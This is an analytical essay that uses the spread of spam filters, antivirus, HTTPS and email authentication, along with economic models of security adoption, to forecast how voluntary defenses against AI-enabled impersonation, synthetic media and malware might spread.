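# What the spread of spam filtering, HTTPS and email authentication predicts about voluntary defenses against AI misuse

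## Four older defenses, three AI threats, and what counts as voluntary

A voluntary security defense is a tool or technical standard that protects people from online attack or deception and that no law requires them to use. The internet depends on many such defenses. Some are nearly universal. Hardly any mailbox lacks a spam filter, and most web traffic is encrypted. Others have been only partly used for years because people installed them but never switched them on, or have gone decades without being widely installed. Companies and governments are now promoting new defenses against people who use AI to deceive, defraud or break into computers. Many of these are also voluntary, so the history of the older tools is a natural basis for forecasting how widely the new ones will be used.

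Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, make a similar comparison between the protocols of the early internet and those that now connect AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to outside tools. They call the analogy imperfect, partly because of speed. The leading agent protocol had more than 70,000 potential servers about fifteen months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Slow adoption of defenses was already a problem in the 1990s, and a defense against AI misuse that took twenty years to spread might arrive after the problem had changed.

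### The older defenses

Spam filtering catches unwanted mail, including unsolicited advertising, fraud and malicious attachments, before the recipient sees it. In the early days many people installed filters themselves. Now the mailbox provider, such as Google or a firm's IT department, usually filters every account and the user does nothing. Whoever decides to filter gets most of the benefit, because a provider with a bad filter has angry customers and full disks. The drawback is that filters occasionally send legitimate messages to the junk folder.

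Antivirus software guards a computer against malware, programs that damage, spy on or hijack the machine they run on. It compares files with known malicious ones, and newer products also monitor running programs and can halt one that suddenly starts encrypting every document. The computer's owner installs it, or it comes with the operating system. The owner benefits first, but strangers also benefit, because an infected machine often infects others. Economists call effects on people other than the one who decides externalities or spillovers. In November 1988, for example, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-replicating program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of all those on the internet at the time.

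HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and proves which site the browser has reached. Without it, someone on the network between them can read a password, alter a page or forge one. The site's owner installs it and needs a certificate, a digital document in which a recognized authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site's name. Browser makers build support for it into their browsers. Visitors get most of the benefit, because it protects their passwords and card numbers. HTTPS does not guarantee that a site is honest, since a fraudster can get a certificate for a fraudulent shop and encrypt the connection to it.

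Email authentication exists because anyone can type any name into the sender line of an email. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for that domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to the message. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain owner ask for mail that fails to be delivered anyway, treated as suspicious, or refused. The system works only if domain owners publish these records and mailbox providers check them and act on the results. Recipients gain most because forged messages are meant to fool them, although a bank that is often impersonated in scams also has its own reasons to care. These checks don't stop a scammer who registers a lookalike domain, because the scammer can publish valid records for it.

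### The AI threats

Synthetic media means images, audio or video that someone made or substantially altered with AI. Most of it deceives nobody, and the threat comes from the part that circulates as a record of real events. In November 2026 a Facebook reel appeared to show a crowd in Gosport, England, chanting "Deport" at an anti-immigration protest. Gosport had seen real protests of that kind, which would have made the clip easier to believe. The reel's own caption labelled it as AI-generated, according to *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026), a fact-check that Lead Stories published despite the label.

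Some labels are embedded in the file instead. A month earlier, a widely shared video showed an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway median. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in it, a sign that OpenAI's software had made the clip. Viewers can't see this kind of watermark, so someone has to suspect the video and run it through the right tool.

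Impersonation means posing as a particular person or organization that the victim has reason to trust. It is far older than AI, but a familiar voice or face on a call is no longer good evidence of who is calling. In November 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people over a scheme that, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), defrauded companies around the world of more than $100 million. ("Super intelligence" is the department's term for what most people call AI.) ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) puts the sum at about $129 million and the number of companies targeted in the thousands, with hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a Florida pet food company among the victims.

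Prosecutors allege that an employee in accounting would get an email, supposedly from the chief executive, about a confidential transaction. The defendants would then allegedly phone or video call the employee, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. After that, a supposed lawyer, apparently often a man with a handwritten script, would ask for the money. No court has yet tried these allegations. If the account is right, email authentication would have helped only with the first email, and only if it forged the company's own domain. None of the four older defenses would have protected against the call.

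It is unclear how much AI contributes to impersonation scams. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints about such schemes between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses above $1.6 billion, or about $26,000 a complaint. Those totals include scams that didn't use AI, so they measure the size of an old problem that AI can make worse.

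Attackers can use AI to write malware or to help run it. In the first case, a chatbot writes the code, which then behaves like any other program. In the second, the malware calls on an AI model while it is running. As an example of the first, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that a teenager in Japan allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks, an anime company, which disrupted its services and deleted those accounts. Evidence of the second comes mostly from security firms. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers had begun to use, in real operations, malware that changes its behavior while running. The group's 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to teams of AI agents that work autonomously.

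AI-enabled malware probably isn't widespread so far. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 samples for Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the firm's protection software. The rest, about 97%, existed only in sandboxes, which are isolated test machines, and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Most were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions. McBroom adds that ordinary detection catches them, because AI changes how someone writes the code, not how it runs.

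This result calls for some caution because Palo Alto Networks sells the detection in question and sees mainly its own customers' machines. A sample also gets into a collection like this one because somebody noticed the AI in it, so malware that a chatbot wrote but that looks like any other malware may well be missing. Still, 12 out of 405 is evidence against assuming that every AI-written virus on a public website is also circulating elsewhere.

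### What "without regulation" can mean

People often say that spam filters or HTTPS spread without regulation. "Without regulation" covers at least three situations, which have little in common except that no law binds everyone.

Adopting a defense is a free choice when nobody pressures people to use it and those who go without it lose only its protection. For example, a person installs antivirus software on a home computer because a virus would be a nuisance.

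A private requirement is a condition that a company sets for others who depend on it. The payment card industry required HTTPS for financial transactions while most of the web still did without it, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and the largest mailbox providers now refuse bulk mail from senders who haven't set up authentication. No law imposes these conditions, but a shop that refuses the card industry's condition can't take cards. Companies with this kind of reach are gatekeepers, because so much traffic passes through them that their rules bind nearly everyone. Browser warnings about unencrypted sites are a milder form of pressure, since visitors can ignore them, but few shopkeepers want "Not secure" next to their shop's name. "Voluntary," in the sense of "not required by law," covers private requirements as well as free choice, so a defense can count as voluntary even when people adopt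 it under considerable pressure.

Sometimes a legal mandate covers only some actors. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, but the requirement did not apply to private websites. It may still have affected them if it created demand for better tools and for people who knew how to use them, though it's hard to know how large that effect would be.

Most of the histories mix these situations, HTTPS most of all. Bucknall and colleagues credit its eventual spread to free certificates from a service called Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and the federal deadline, all of which came long after the card industry's rule. They don't estimate how much each factor contributed, which would be difficult because the later changes came within a few years of one another.

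Predictions based on this history depend on why each defense spread. Someone might argue that HTTPS spread without regulation, so labels on AI-made video will too. If HTTPS spread mainly because certificates became free, then making labels free and easy should help a lot. If it spread mainly because of browser warnings, labels would need a gatekeeper with both the power and a reason to penalize unlabelled video, which is much harder to arrange. And if the federal deadline mattered more than people remember, it is partly false that HTTPS spread without regulation.

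Official backing is not enough to make a standard spread. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations and vendors including IBM backed a rival to TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. The rival's specifications became so complex that engineers struggled to build versions that worked together, and the official mandates in the US and Europe faded. Bucknall and colleagues write that by the early 1990s, many of the committees drafting the rival standards were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

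### Adoption, enforcement and harm

A statement that a defense "succeeded" can also mean several things. It can mean that people adopted the defense, by installing or publishing it, or that they enforce it, by acting on its results, for example by rejecting a message that fails a check. A domain owner who publishes a DMARC record with the instruction to deliver failing mail anyway has adopted DMARC but does not enforce it. Owners have a decent reason to begin this way, because they can collect reports on who is sending mail under the domain's name and fix mistakes before legitimate messages start bouncing. But if an owner stops there, surveys still count the domain as having adopted DMARC, even though its record blocks no forged mail.

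A defense can also be switched on but not work. The most widely used agent protocol, the Model Context Protocol, introduced an optional way for servers to check who may connect to them. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found that 96.6% of real-world servers using such checks had a flaw in how they registered clients. Some of the flaws would let an attacker intercept authorization codes. A count of servers with authorization would have treated all of these flawed servers as protected.

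Harm is the outcome people care about, and it can stay the same even under strict enforcement because attackers can switch methods. If mailbox providers reject every forged bank email, a scammer can register a lookalike domain or call the victim instead, and the FBI finds that people posing as officials already make contact mainly by phone. But if a handful of providers hold most of the world's mailboxes and all of them enforce a check, harm might fall a lot even though a survey of every mail server shows little adoption.

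Adoption is the easiest of these to measure and the least interesting. A researcher can scan the public records of a million domains and count how many have published email authentication records. Finding out what happens to mail that fails authentication requires sending test messages or getting data from mail providers. Harm figures depend on victims who notice and report, and even good figures don't show what would have happened without the defense. The historical record therefore has much more data on adoption than on harm, and a forecast for AI misuse based only on adoption curves can predict only how widely defenses will be installed.

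Four views of why defenses spread or stall lead to different forecasts for AI misuse:

1. A defense spreads when it protects whoever installs it, as spam filters and antivirus software do, and needs little cooperation from anyone else.
2. Free tools and changed defaults can move nearly everyone, even people who gain little themselves, and HTTPS is the proof.
3. Private requirements bring compliance without much protection, because people do the minimum that the gatekeeper checks, as many domain owners have done with email authentication.
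4. Some defenses stall without law or subsidy, because they do little for early adopters until many others join, as happened with efforts to secure the internet's naming and routing systems and telephone caller ID.

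## Why a useful defense can fail to spread

The four views disagree about what gets people to adopt a defense, but each depends on what a person would give up and gain by adopting it. The benefit of some defenses depends on how many others have already adopted them. A tool that everyone would be better off having can then go unused for years, even when everyone acts sensibly. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) presents a simple model of how this happens. At the time, the US government wanted secure versions of the internet's basic protocols in use quickly but had no sure way to get people to install them.

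### The tipping point

Ozment and Schechter model a network in which each user decides whether to install a defense. Installing it costs each user a fixed amount, c, in money and trouble. The benefit to each user is B(x), where x is the share of users who already have the defense, and B(x) never falls as x grows. To keep the model simple, they assume that everyone gets the same benefit and that it doesn't matter which users have adopted. They also assume that people can install the defense instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so no one has a reason to act on guesses about what others will do later. A user adopts when B(x) is greater than c and otherwise waits.

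For the benefit they adapt a curve from Odlyzko and Tilly's work on the value of networks:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and M is the benefit each user gets once everyone has adopted. When x is 1, the formula reduces to ln(e^M), which is M. The curve rises steeply and then flattens because a user gains more when the first tenth of the network joins than when the last tenth does.

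The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let M be 3, which makes Q about 19.1, and let the cost be 1.5. If everyone adopts, each user gets a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1.5. But the first adopter in a large network gets almost no benefit and loses nearly the whole 1.5. When 10% have adopted, the benefit is still only about 1.07. The benefit equals the cost at the tipping point, x = (e^1.5 − 1) / 19.1, or about 18% of users. A campaign that signed up 15% of users would stall because the next user would still lose by adopting, but once adoption passes the tipping point, everyone else joins without a push.

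If a subsidy cuts the cost to 0.5, the tipping point falls to about 3%, because the curve is so steep early on.

These percentages depend heavily on the curve. Under Metcalfe's law, the better-known rule that a network's value to a user grows in proportion to the number of other users, the tipping point with the same M and costs is about 50% without the subsidy and 17% with it. So the model explains why adoption can get stuck, but it can't reliably forecast adoption without the real costs and benefits, which are hard to measure.

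Economists also dispute how often people get stuck in this way. According to Ozment and Schechter, Liebowitz and Margolis find little evidence that such effects lead to market failure, because property rights, private deals or government action usually let people capture the benefits. Farrell and Saloner showed that similar firms with full knowledge of one another's interests will always move to a better standard, so in their model firms get stuck because they lack information. Both arguments fit a few dozen large firms better than the internet, where millions of people would gain from a defense but have no practical way to pay those who would lose.

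### Proving who sent a message

Defenses that prove identity have another problem. Suppose Bob has installed a system that checks signatures on email, and an unsigned message arrives that seems to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery and Bob should reject it, but if she has never heard of signatures, it may well be real. Bob usually can't tell whether she signs her mail. If he accepts unsigned mail, forgers won't sign theirs, and the system gives him almost no protection. If he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who hasn't adopted it.

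The cost of being cut off shrinks as more people adopt. If it is 2(1 − x), again for illustration, Bob's total cost is 1.5 + 2(1 − x). The benefit curve then meets the cost at about 54% of users, up from 18%. The subsidy that nearly eliminated the earlier tipping point lowers this one only to about 30%.

Bob needs a trustworthy way to find out which domains sign their mail, and he can't phone everyone to ask. If a public record stated that Alice's domain signs its mail, he could reject unsigned messages in her name and still accept them from everyone else, which would remove the extra burden. The record must also be hard to forge, and Ozment and Schechter hoped that signing the internet's directory of names would prevent forgery.

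### Six remedies

Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to get adoption past a tipping point. The bluntest is a full mandate, which requires everyone to adopt and penalizes those who don't. For the first adopter, avoiding the penalty has to be worth more than the whole cost of adopting, 1.5 in the example. Because real users differ, a mandate also applies to people who would lose by adopting even if everyone did, so whoever imposes it must either cover their costs or face their resistance. Ozment and Schechter considered full mandates unworkable for the internet because no government has authority over all of it.

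A partial mandate requires only enough users to adopt a defense to pass the tipping point, 18% in the example, after which the rest adopt it by choice. Governments can impose one on their own agencies and suppliers. Companies can impose one too, as card companies did when they required merchants to use HTTPS, but by 2006 that rule had not brought the rest of the web past the tipping point.

Bundling means shipping the defense with something people want anyway. It works best when that other thing is useful from the first day, since early adopters are the ones who need the incentive.

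Some tools can spread inside one organization at a time. Companies bought the first fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer without exposing the password to eavesdroppers, spread similarly. People mostly use it to reach their own organization's machines, so a company that switched got nearly the full benefit at once, and its administrators could order the switch. But adoption that starts inside an organization can also stay there. Companies use IPsec, a system for encrypting internet traffic, to connect staff to the office network, and Ozment and Schechter found that this had not helped it spread elsewhere.

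Coordination gets organizations to adopt a defense together, in a group large enough to benefit. Someone has to recruit the members, draft the agreement and make sure everyone keeps to it. The last remedy, subsidy, lowers the cost of adoption, either by rewarding adopters or by paying for software that makes it cheaper for everyone.

Ozment and Schechter expected that combining a partial mandate, bundling and subsidies would bring DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, to most of those who would benefit, though they weren't sure how fast. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues put its adoption in the single digits, which they attribute partly to collective action problems. The remedies may have been too small. Still, Ozment and Schechter's model is evidently better for explaining why a defense is stuck than for estimating how strong the remedies need to be.

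### Defenses that people switch off

In the model, a defense burdens a user only once, when they adopt it. Real defenses keep causing trouble because they sometimes block legitimate activity. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018), a draft written for the engineers who set internet standards, compares two rates. P is how often a defense stops a real attack, and Q is how often it makes a legitimate operation fail, for instance because somebody misconfigured a server. (This Q is unrelated to the Q in the benefit curve.) If Q is much greater than P, nearly every failure a user sees is a false one, and the sensible response is to turn the defense off. Users are more tempted to do this when someone else made the mistake and they can't fix it. Trammell adds that after enough false failures, people may treat even those caused by real attacks as a nuisance.

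Trammell argues from the histories of four protocols and doesn't estimate P or Q for them, so the draft offers a plausible mechanism but little measurement of it. Of the networks that were checking internet routes against signed records, two thirds only ranked failing routes lower. This fits the mechanism well, because it suggests that they feared mistakes in the records.

Axelsson (1999) made a similar argument earlier about intrusion detection, which means watching a computer system's logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson calculated that such a system can raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events and still be useful. The figure assumes a small office that logs a million events a day and suffers one or two attempted break-ins, so it would differ elsewhere. Axelsson believed that with more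 false alarms, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alarm. That is a guess about how people behave, but it seems plausible because people often ignore oversensitive fire alarms.

Deciding whether to turn off a defense differs from deciding whether to buy one, because the owner has already paid for it. *An Analytical Approach to the Adoption of Asymmetric Bidirectional Firewalls* (Khouzani, Sen and Shroff, 2012) models internet providers that can buy a firewall, which screens traffic for attacks, and later disable it. A provider that already owns one weighs its protection only against the drawbacks of running it, including slower connections and blocked legitimate traffic.

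Some people have good reason not to adopt a defense. Moore and Anderson (2011), in the survey *Economics and Internet Security*, describe Herley's argument that users are right to reject much security advice. If everyone inspected the address of every website for signs of fraud, the lost time would be worth more than the money stolen. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves that for a broad class of defenses, a person who weighs costs and losses evenly should never spend more than 37% of the loss they would expect without protection. Low adoption alone is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

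### Spillovers and free-riding

People can spend the right amount on security for themselves and still spend too little for everyone else. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare insecure computers to air pollution and traffic congestion, since the people who connect them to the internet don't bear all the consequences. In an example they take from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking the hard disk, but might not pay it to stop one that uses the computer to attack Microsoft, even if the damage to Microsoft is much larger.

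A defense works better when the party who could prevent a loss also has to bear it. Anderson and Moore write that banks in the United States generally had to refund disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. Hidden marks in AI-generated text can create the same mismatch. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that the company that pays to embed the mark may not be the one that benefits from checking it.

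Spillovers also give people a reason to rely on others' defenses instead of paying for their own. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models computers that can catch an infection directly from an attacker or from an infected neighbor. Its graphs assume a 1% chance of direct infection, ten neighbors on average, and a 50% chance that an infected neighbor passes the infection on. If we add an illustrative loss of $1,000 for each infected owner, the paper's equations give the prices people would be willing to pay for protection.

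The first case is a perfect defense. If no one else has it, infection is almost certain, so protection is worth about $993 to an owner. If everyone else has it, the only danger is the 1% chance of a direct attack, and protection is worth $10. At a price of $100, about 81% of owners buy it. The rest free-ride, because the buyers have made the network safe enough for them to take the chance. Parents free-ride in much the same way when they skip a vaccination because other people's children have had it.

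A weaker defense might stop direct attacks but not infections from neighbors. It is worth $10 if everyone else has it, but only about 7 cents if no one else does, because the neighbors will almost certainly infect the machine anyway. At any price in between, everyone buying and no one buying are both stable outcomes, so adoption can stay at zero.

Between these extremes, Lelarge and Bolot find that improving a defense can reduce the number of people who use it. When a tool is mediocre, many people must use it before anyone is reasonably safe. As the tool gets better, some of them can drop out and still be fairly safe. Khouzani and colleagues reach a similar result for firewalls. The better a firewall is at blocking attacks that leave a provider's network, the more it protects other providers, and the fewer of them install one. These results concern idealized networks, so they show that the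 effect is possible but not whether any real product has lost many customers this way.

Lelarge distinguishes two effects of one person's adoption that are easily confused. It can make others safer, and it can give them more reason to adopt, but the first often happens without the second. If each adoption makes the next person more willing to adopt, a temporary policy push can be enough, because adoption continues by itself past the tipping point. If people free-ride, the push has to continue, because each new adopter gives someone else a reason to quit.

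### Attackers who adapt, and gatekeepers

Most of these models assume that attackers don't adapt. Lelarge and Bolot fix the chance of infection, and Khouzani and colleagues fix the number of attackers and the rate at which they strike. Moore and Anderson similarly criticize several influential models of security spending for assuming that only defenders plan. Real attackers respond to new defenses. When British banks began to require a PIN in place of a signature, fraud in shops fell, but criminals turned to cloning cards for use in foreign cash machines and to buying by phone and online, where no one asked for a PIN. Total card fraud rose between 2005 and 2008.

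Attackers' adaptation can help or hurt adoption. If attackers look for whoever is still unprotected, holding out becomes more dangerous as others adopt, and the tipping point comes sooner. If they switch to a method that the defense doesn't cover, such as telephoning victims instead of forging email, the benefit B(x) shrinks for everybody, including people who have already adopted the defense. Ozment and Schechter's curve can't represent this change, because it depends only on the share of adopters. Defenders may also have good reason to wait. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Böhme and Moore in which a firm doesn't know which of its weaknesses is easiest to attack. It can be rational for the firm to protect little at first, see where attackers get in, and fix those weaknesses.

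The simple tipping-point model also has no gatekeepers. It assumes that users are all alike and each decides alone, whereas a large mailbox provider or browser maker can decide for hundreds of millions of people. *Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg, 2012) simulates the adoption of secure internet routing and shows how much large players can change the outcome. Ten early adopters (five big carriers and five companies, such as Google and Facebook, that send a lot of traffic) led 85% of networks to adopt. Several assumptions helped produce this result. Networks that had adopted chose the secure route whenever two routes were otherwise equally good, so carriers that held out lost traffic and the revenue that came with it. Each carrier that adopted also set up a light version for its smallest customers. These customers make up about 85% of all networks, so most of the adopters in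 the simulation never made a decision.

Companies that are well placed to stop abuse still need a reason to act. Internet providers are in a good position to deal with infected home computers, because they can see the traffic and know the customer's address. But Moore and Anderson report that providers most often do nothing when notified that a customer's machine is infected. Infected customers cost a provider little, while warning them leads to expensive phone calls. The German government responded by coordinating and subsidizing a national call center to take those calls.

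## Spam filters and antivirus, and the view that tools spread when they protect whoever installs them

Someone who installs a spam filter gets a cleaner inbox the same day, whether or not anyone else has one, and the people who write to them don't have to change anything. Networked defenses, by contrast, get stuck below a tipping point because the first people to adopt them gain almost nothing. In Ozment and Schechter's model, the benefit B(x) of a spam filter would be about the same whether nobody or everybody had adopted one, so each person would only have to weigh it against the cost. On the first of the four views, this is why spam filters and antivirus software spread without a law, and new defenses will spread too if they protect whoever pays for them.

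### The case that security markets mostly work

Dourado's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) defends a broad version of this view. Dourado was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and was responding to writers who argued that governments must step in because security has spillovers and markets neglect them.

Dourado replies that a spillover is a market failure only when people don't make a trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Often they do make it. The economist Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and apple growers and found that growers routinely paid for pollination. Economists had cited this as a standard case of market failure because bees pollinate the orchards and orchards feed the bees, and they assumed that neither side paid the other. Where bargaining is impractical, a business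 can sometimes weigh the competing interests instead. Smokers and nonsmokers can't negotiate every time someone walks into a bar, but an owner who picks the wrong smoking rule loses customers.

The part of the argument most relevant to antivirus is about inframarginal externalities, which is what economists call spillovers from things people would do anyway. A bank's security might protect the whole economy as well as the bank. Even if that spillover is enormous, it justifies a subsidy only if the bank would otherwise skip a further precaution whose total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost. Dourado thinks firms will update their servers and install virus detection just to protect their own assets, and complains that critics rarely name a worthwhile precaution that firms neglect.

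That is a fair challenge, though there was at least one good candidate in 2012, since most websites didn't yet encrypt their traffic. Dourado's evidence that firms spend enough is also thin, because much of it comes from surveys in which executives said security was a priority, and few executives would say otherwise.

The argument is weaker for home computers, whose owners lose little when their machines attack strangers. Dourado compares the internet provider to the bar owner, and argues that providers who let infected customers stay online must believe their customers prefer this to higher prices. But this treats whatever providers do as evidence of what people want, and the victims are often another provider's customers.

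Dourado's *Internet Security without Law* (2012) points to informal policing as a check on harm that crosses from one provider to another. Networks nearly always exchange traffic under handshake deals, so they can drop a badly behaved neighbor at will. In one survey of 142,210 agreements, more than 99.5% were of this kind. In November 2008 two large carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers included criminals running several botnets (networks of infected computers controlled remotely). Spam worldwide fell by about two thirds almost at once.

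No law required the carriers to act, so the case supports Dourado's claim that the internet can police itself. It is much weaker evidence that people adopt defenses to protect themselves. The carriers acted after Brian Krebs, a *Washington Post* reporter, showed them evidence he had spent four months gathering. The spammers found other hosts, and spam volume recovered within about four months.

### How the filters worked

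The first widely shared defense against spam filtered mail by sender, regardless of content. From 1997, a mail server could check the internet address of an incoming connection against a shared blocklist and refuse mail from known sources of spam. In 2008, one such list held between four and six million addresses at any given time, all of which had sent mail to spamtraps, which are mailboxes that exist only to catch spammers. A provider that uses a blocklist benefits immediately, but somebody has to run the traps and keep the list accurate.

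Other filters examined the message itself. SpamAssassin, a free program that first appeared in 2001, checks each message against a long list of rules that add or subtract points. A subject line in capital letters might add a point, and by default the program marks a message as spam when its total reaches five.

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind before giving up on them. Graham (2002) reports in *A Plan for Spam* that the first rules worked well. Searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Graham also disliked scoring messages because nobody, including the filter's developer, knows what a given number of points means.

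Graham's alternative was to have a program learn from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. The program counts how often each word occurs in each collection, including fragments of web code and the technical headers that readers don't usually see. It then estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam:

p = s / (s + 2g)

Here s is the number of times the word occurs in the spam collection, divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same ratio for legitimate mail. (Graham also caps s and 2g at 1.) Graham doubled g to make the filter less likely to treat a word as a sign of spam, because he thought losing a real message was far worse for most people than receiving spam. Suppose a word occurs 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate ones. Then s is 0.01, 2g is 0.0025, and p is 0.8. Without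 the doubling, p would be about 0.89. Words found only in spam get 0.99, and words found only in legitimate mail get 0.01. A word that appears in neither collection gets 0.4, because Graham reasoned that spam words tend to be familiar.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them. With only three words, whose probabilities are a, b and c, the formula is:

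P = abc / (abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c))

If the words score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.20, then abc is 0.1782 and (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.0008. P is 0.1782 / 0.1790, about 0.996. The third word suggests an innocent message, but the two suspicious words outweigh it. Graham treated any message with P above 0.9 as spam.

The formula assumes that a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before the program looks at any words, which is roughly right for email. It also treats each word as independent evidence, which is wrong, because a message that contains "click" is more likely to contain "unsubscribe". The filter counts such evidence twice, so its probabilities come out too close to 0 or 1. This does little harm if the aim is only to sort mail into two piles, and Graham found that few messages scored near the middle.

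Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. Those figures come from one person's mail, which was probably easier to sort than most people's. Graham wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, and since no spammer mentioned it, the word worked almost like a password. But because Graham wrote about programming, the filter also let through a spam message that named other programming languages.

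Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, with one button for deleting ordinary messages and another for deleting spam. Each filter would suit its owner, and a spammer couldn't write one message that beat millions of different filters. This is the defense that best fits the first view, because the owner gets the whole benefit and needs nobody's help.

Most people ended up with spam filters run by a webmail provider such as Gmail. When a user marks a message as spam, the provider can use the report to protect everyone else. A provider with hundreds of millions of accounts also sees a new wave of spam sooner than a small one, so it can build a better filter, and it can spread the cost over more people.

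### Why good filters did not end spam

Graham expected spammers to give up once filters were good enough. They sent spam because it made money, even though at best 15 people responded per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalog. Filters would force them to write blander messages, which would draw fewer responses until sending spam was no longer worthwhile.

In 2008 researchers at UC San Diego and UC Berkeley measured how often spam led to a sale. According to the internet industry site CircleID, they took over about 1.5% of a botnet called Storm. They changed the links in some of the spam Storm was already sending to lead to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy that the spam advertised, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. Over 26 days, about 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, worth just over $2,700.

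That is about one sale for every 12 million messages, less than a hundredth of the response rate that Graham gave, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. CircleID estimates that the whole botnet was sending almost 900 million messages a day for about $7,000 in sales. The spam could still make money because the botnet's owners sent it from other people's computers. Filters probably cut the return on each message, as Graham predicted, but spammers could make up for it by sending more. If they did, people without filters were worse off than before, which would have given them more reason to get a filter.

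Mail servers accepted only about 24% of the messages, because some addresses didn't exist and some servers refused the sender. The researchers had also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Of the pharmacy messages meant for those accounts, Gmail put about 7 in 100,000 in the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 131 in 100,000. The researchers warned against ranking filters on a single spam campaign, but the department's filter let through far more than the big providers' filters did, as one would expect if a provider's size helps it filter spam.

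Reiley and Rao (2012), in a working version of *The Economics of Spam*, conclude that economies of scale in fighting spam helped concentrate email in the hands of a few providers. People could still run their own mail servers, but they would get more spam or spend more time fighting it. This complicates the first view, because although filtering spread because it protected whoever had it, it spread partly through people moving their mail to companies that filtered it for them.

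In their published paper, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The working version gives the same ratio of harm to spammers' profit, which it puts at three times the ratio for car theft and at least 100 times the ratio for pollution from cars. These numbers are rough. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist's response to the paper, puts the benefit to spammers at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67.

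The estimated costs are the time people spend on spam that gets past the filters and the money firms spend on technology to stop the rest. Spending on filters adds to the total, but Rao and Reiley think the total would have been much higher without private investment in them.

Spam is still a large share of email. Krebs on Security (2017) reports estimates of 70% for 2004, from the filtering company Postini, and 65% for 2017, from Cisco. Kaspersky (2026), a security firm, puts the share for 2025 at 44.99%. The three companies measured different traffic, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Filters have not driven spammers out of business. About 160 billion spam messages go out every day, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, a 2026 essay by Rebecca Coyne in Issues in Science and Technology. Most people barely notice the spam because their provider hides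 it.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act added

The United States also passed a law against spam, so filters weren't quite the only defense. The CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, banned deceptive subject lines and required commercial email to include a postal address and a way to opt out of further messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers could enforce it, but ordinary recipients couldn't sue.

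Coyne argues that the Act did more to make spam respectable than to stop it. By 2003, 36 states had their own spam laws. California and Delaware prohibited unsolicited commercial email, and 26 states let recipients sue. The federal Act overrode state rules on commercial email except those against deception, and Congress gave the FTC no extra money to enforce it. Coyne claims only that the Act stopped the states from trying to end spam, not that they would have succeeded.

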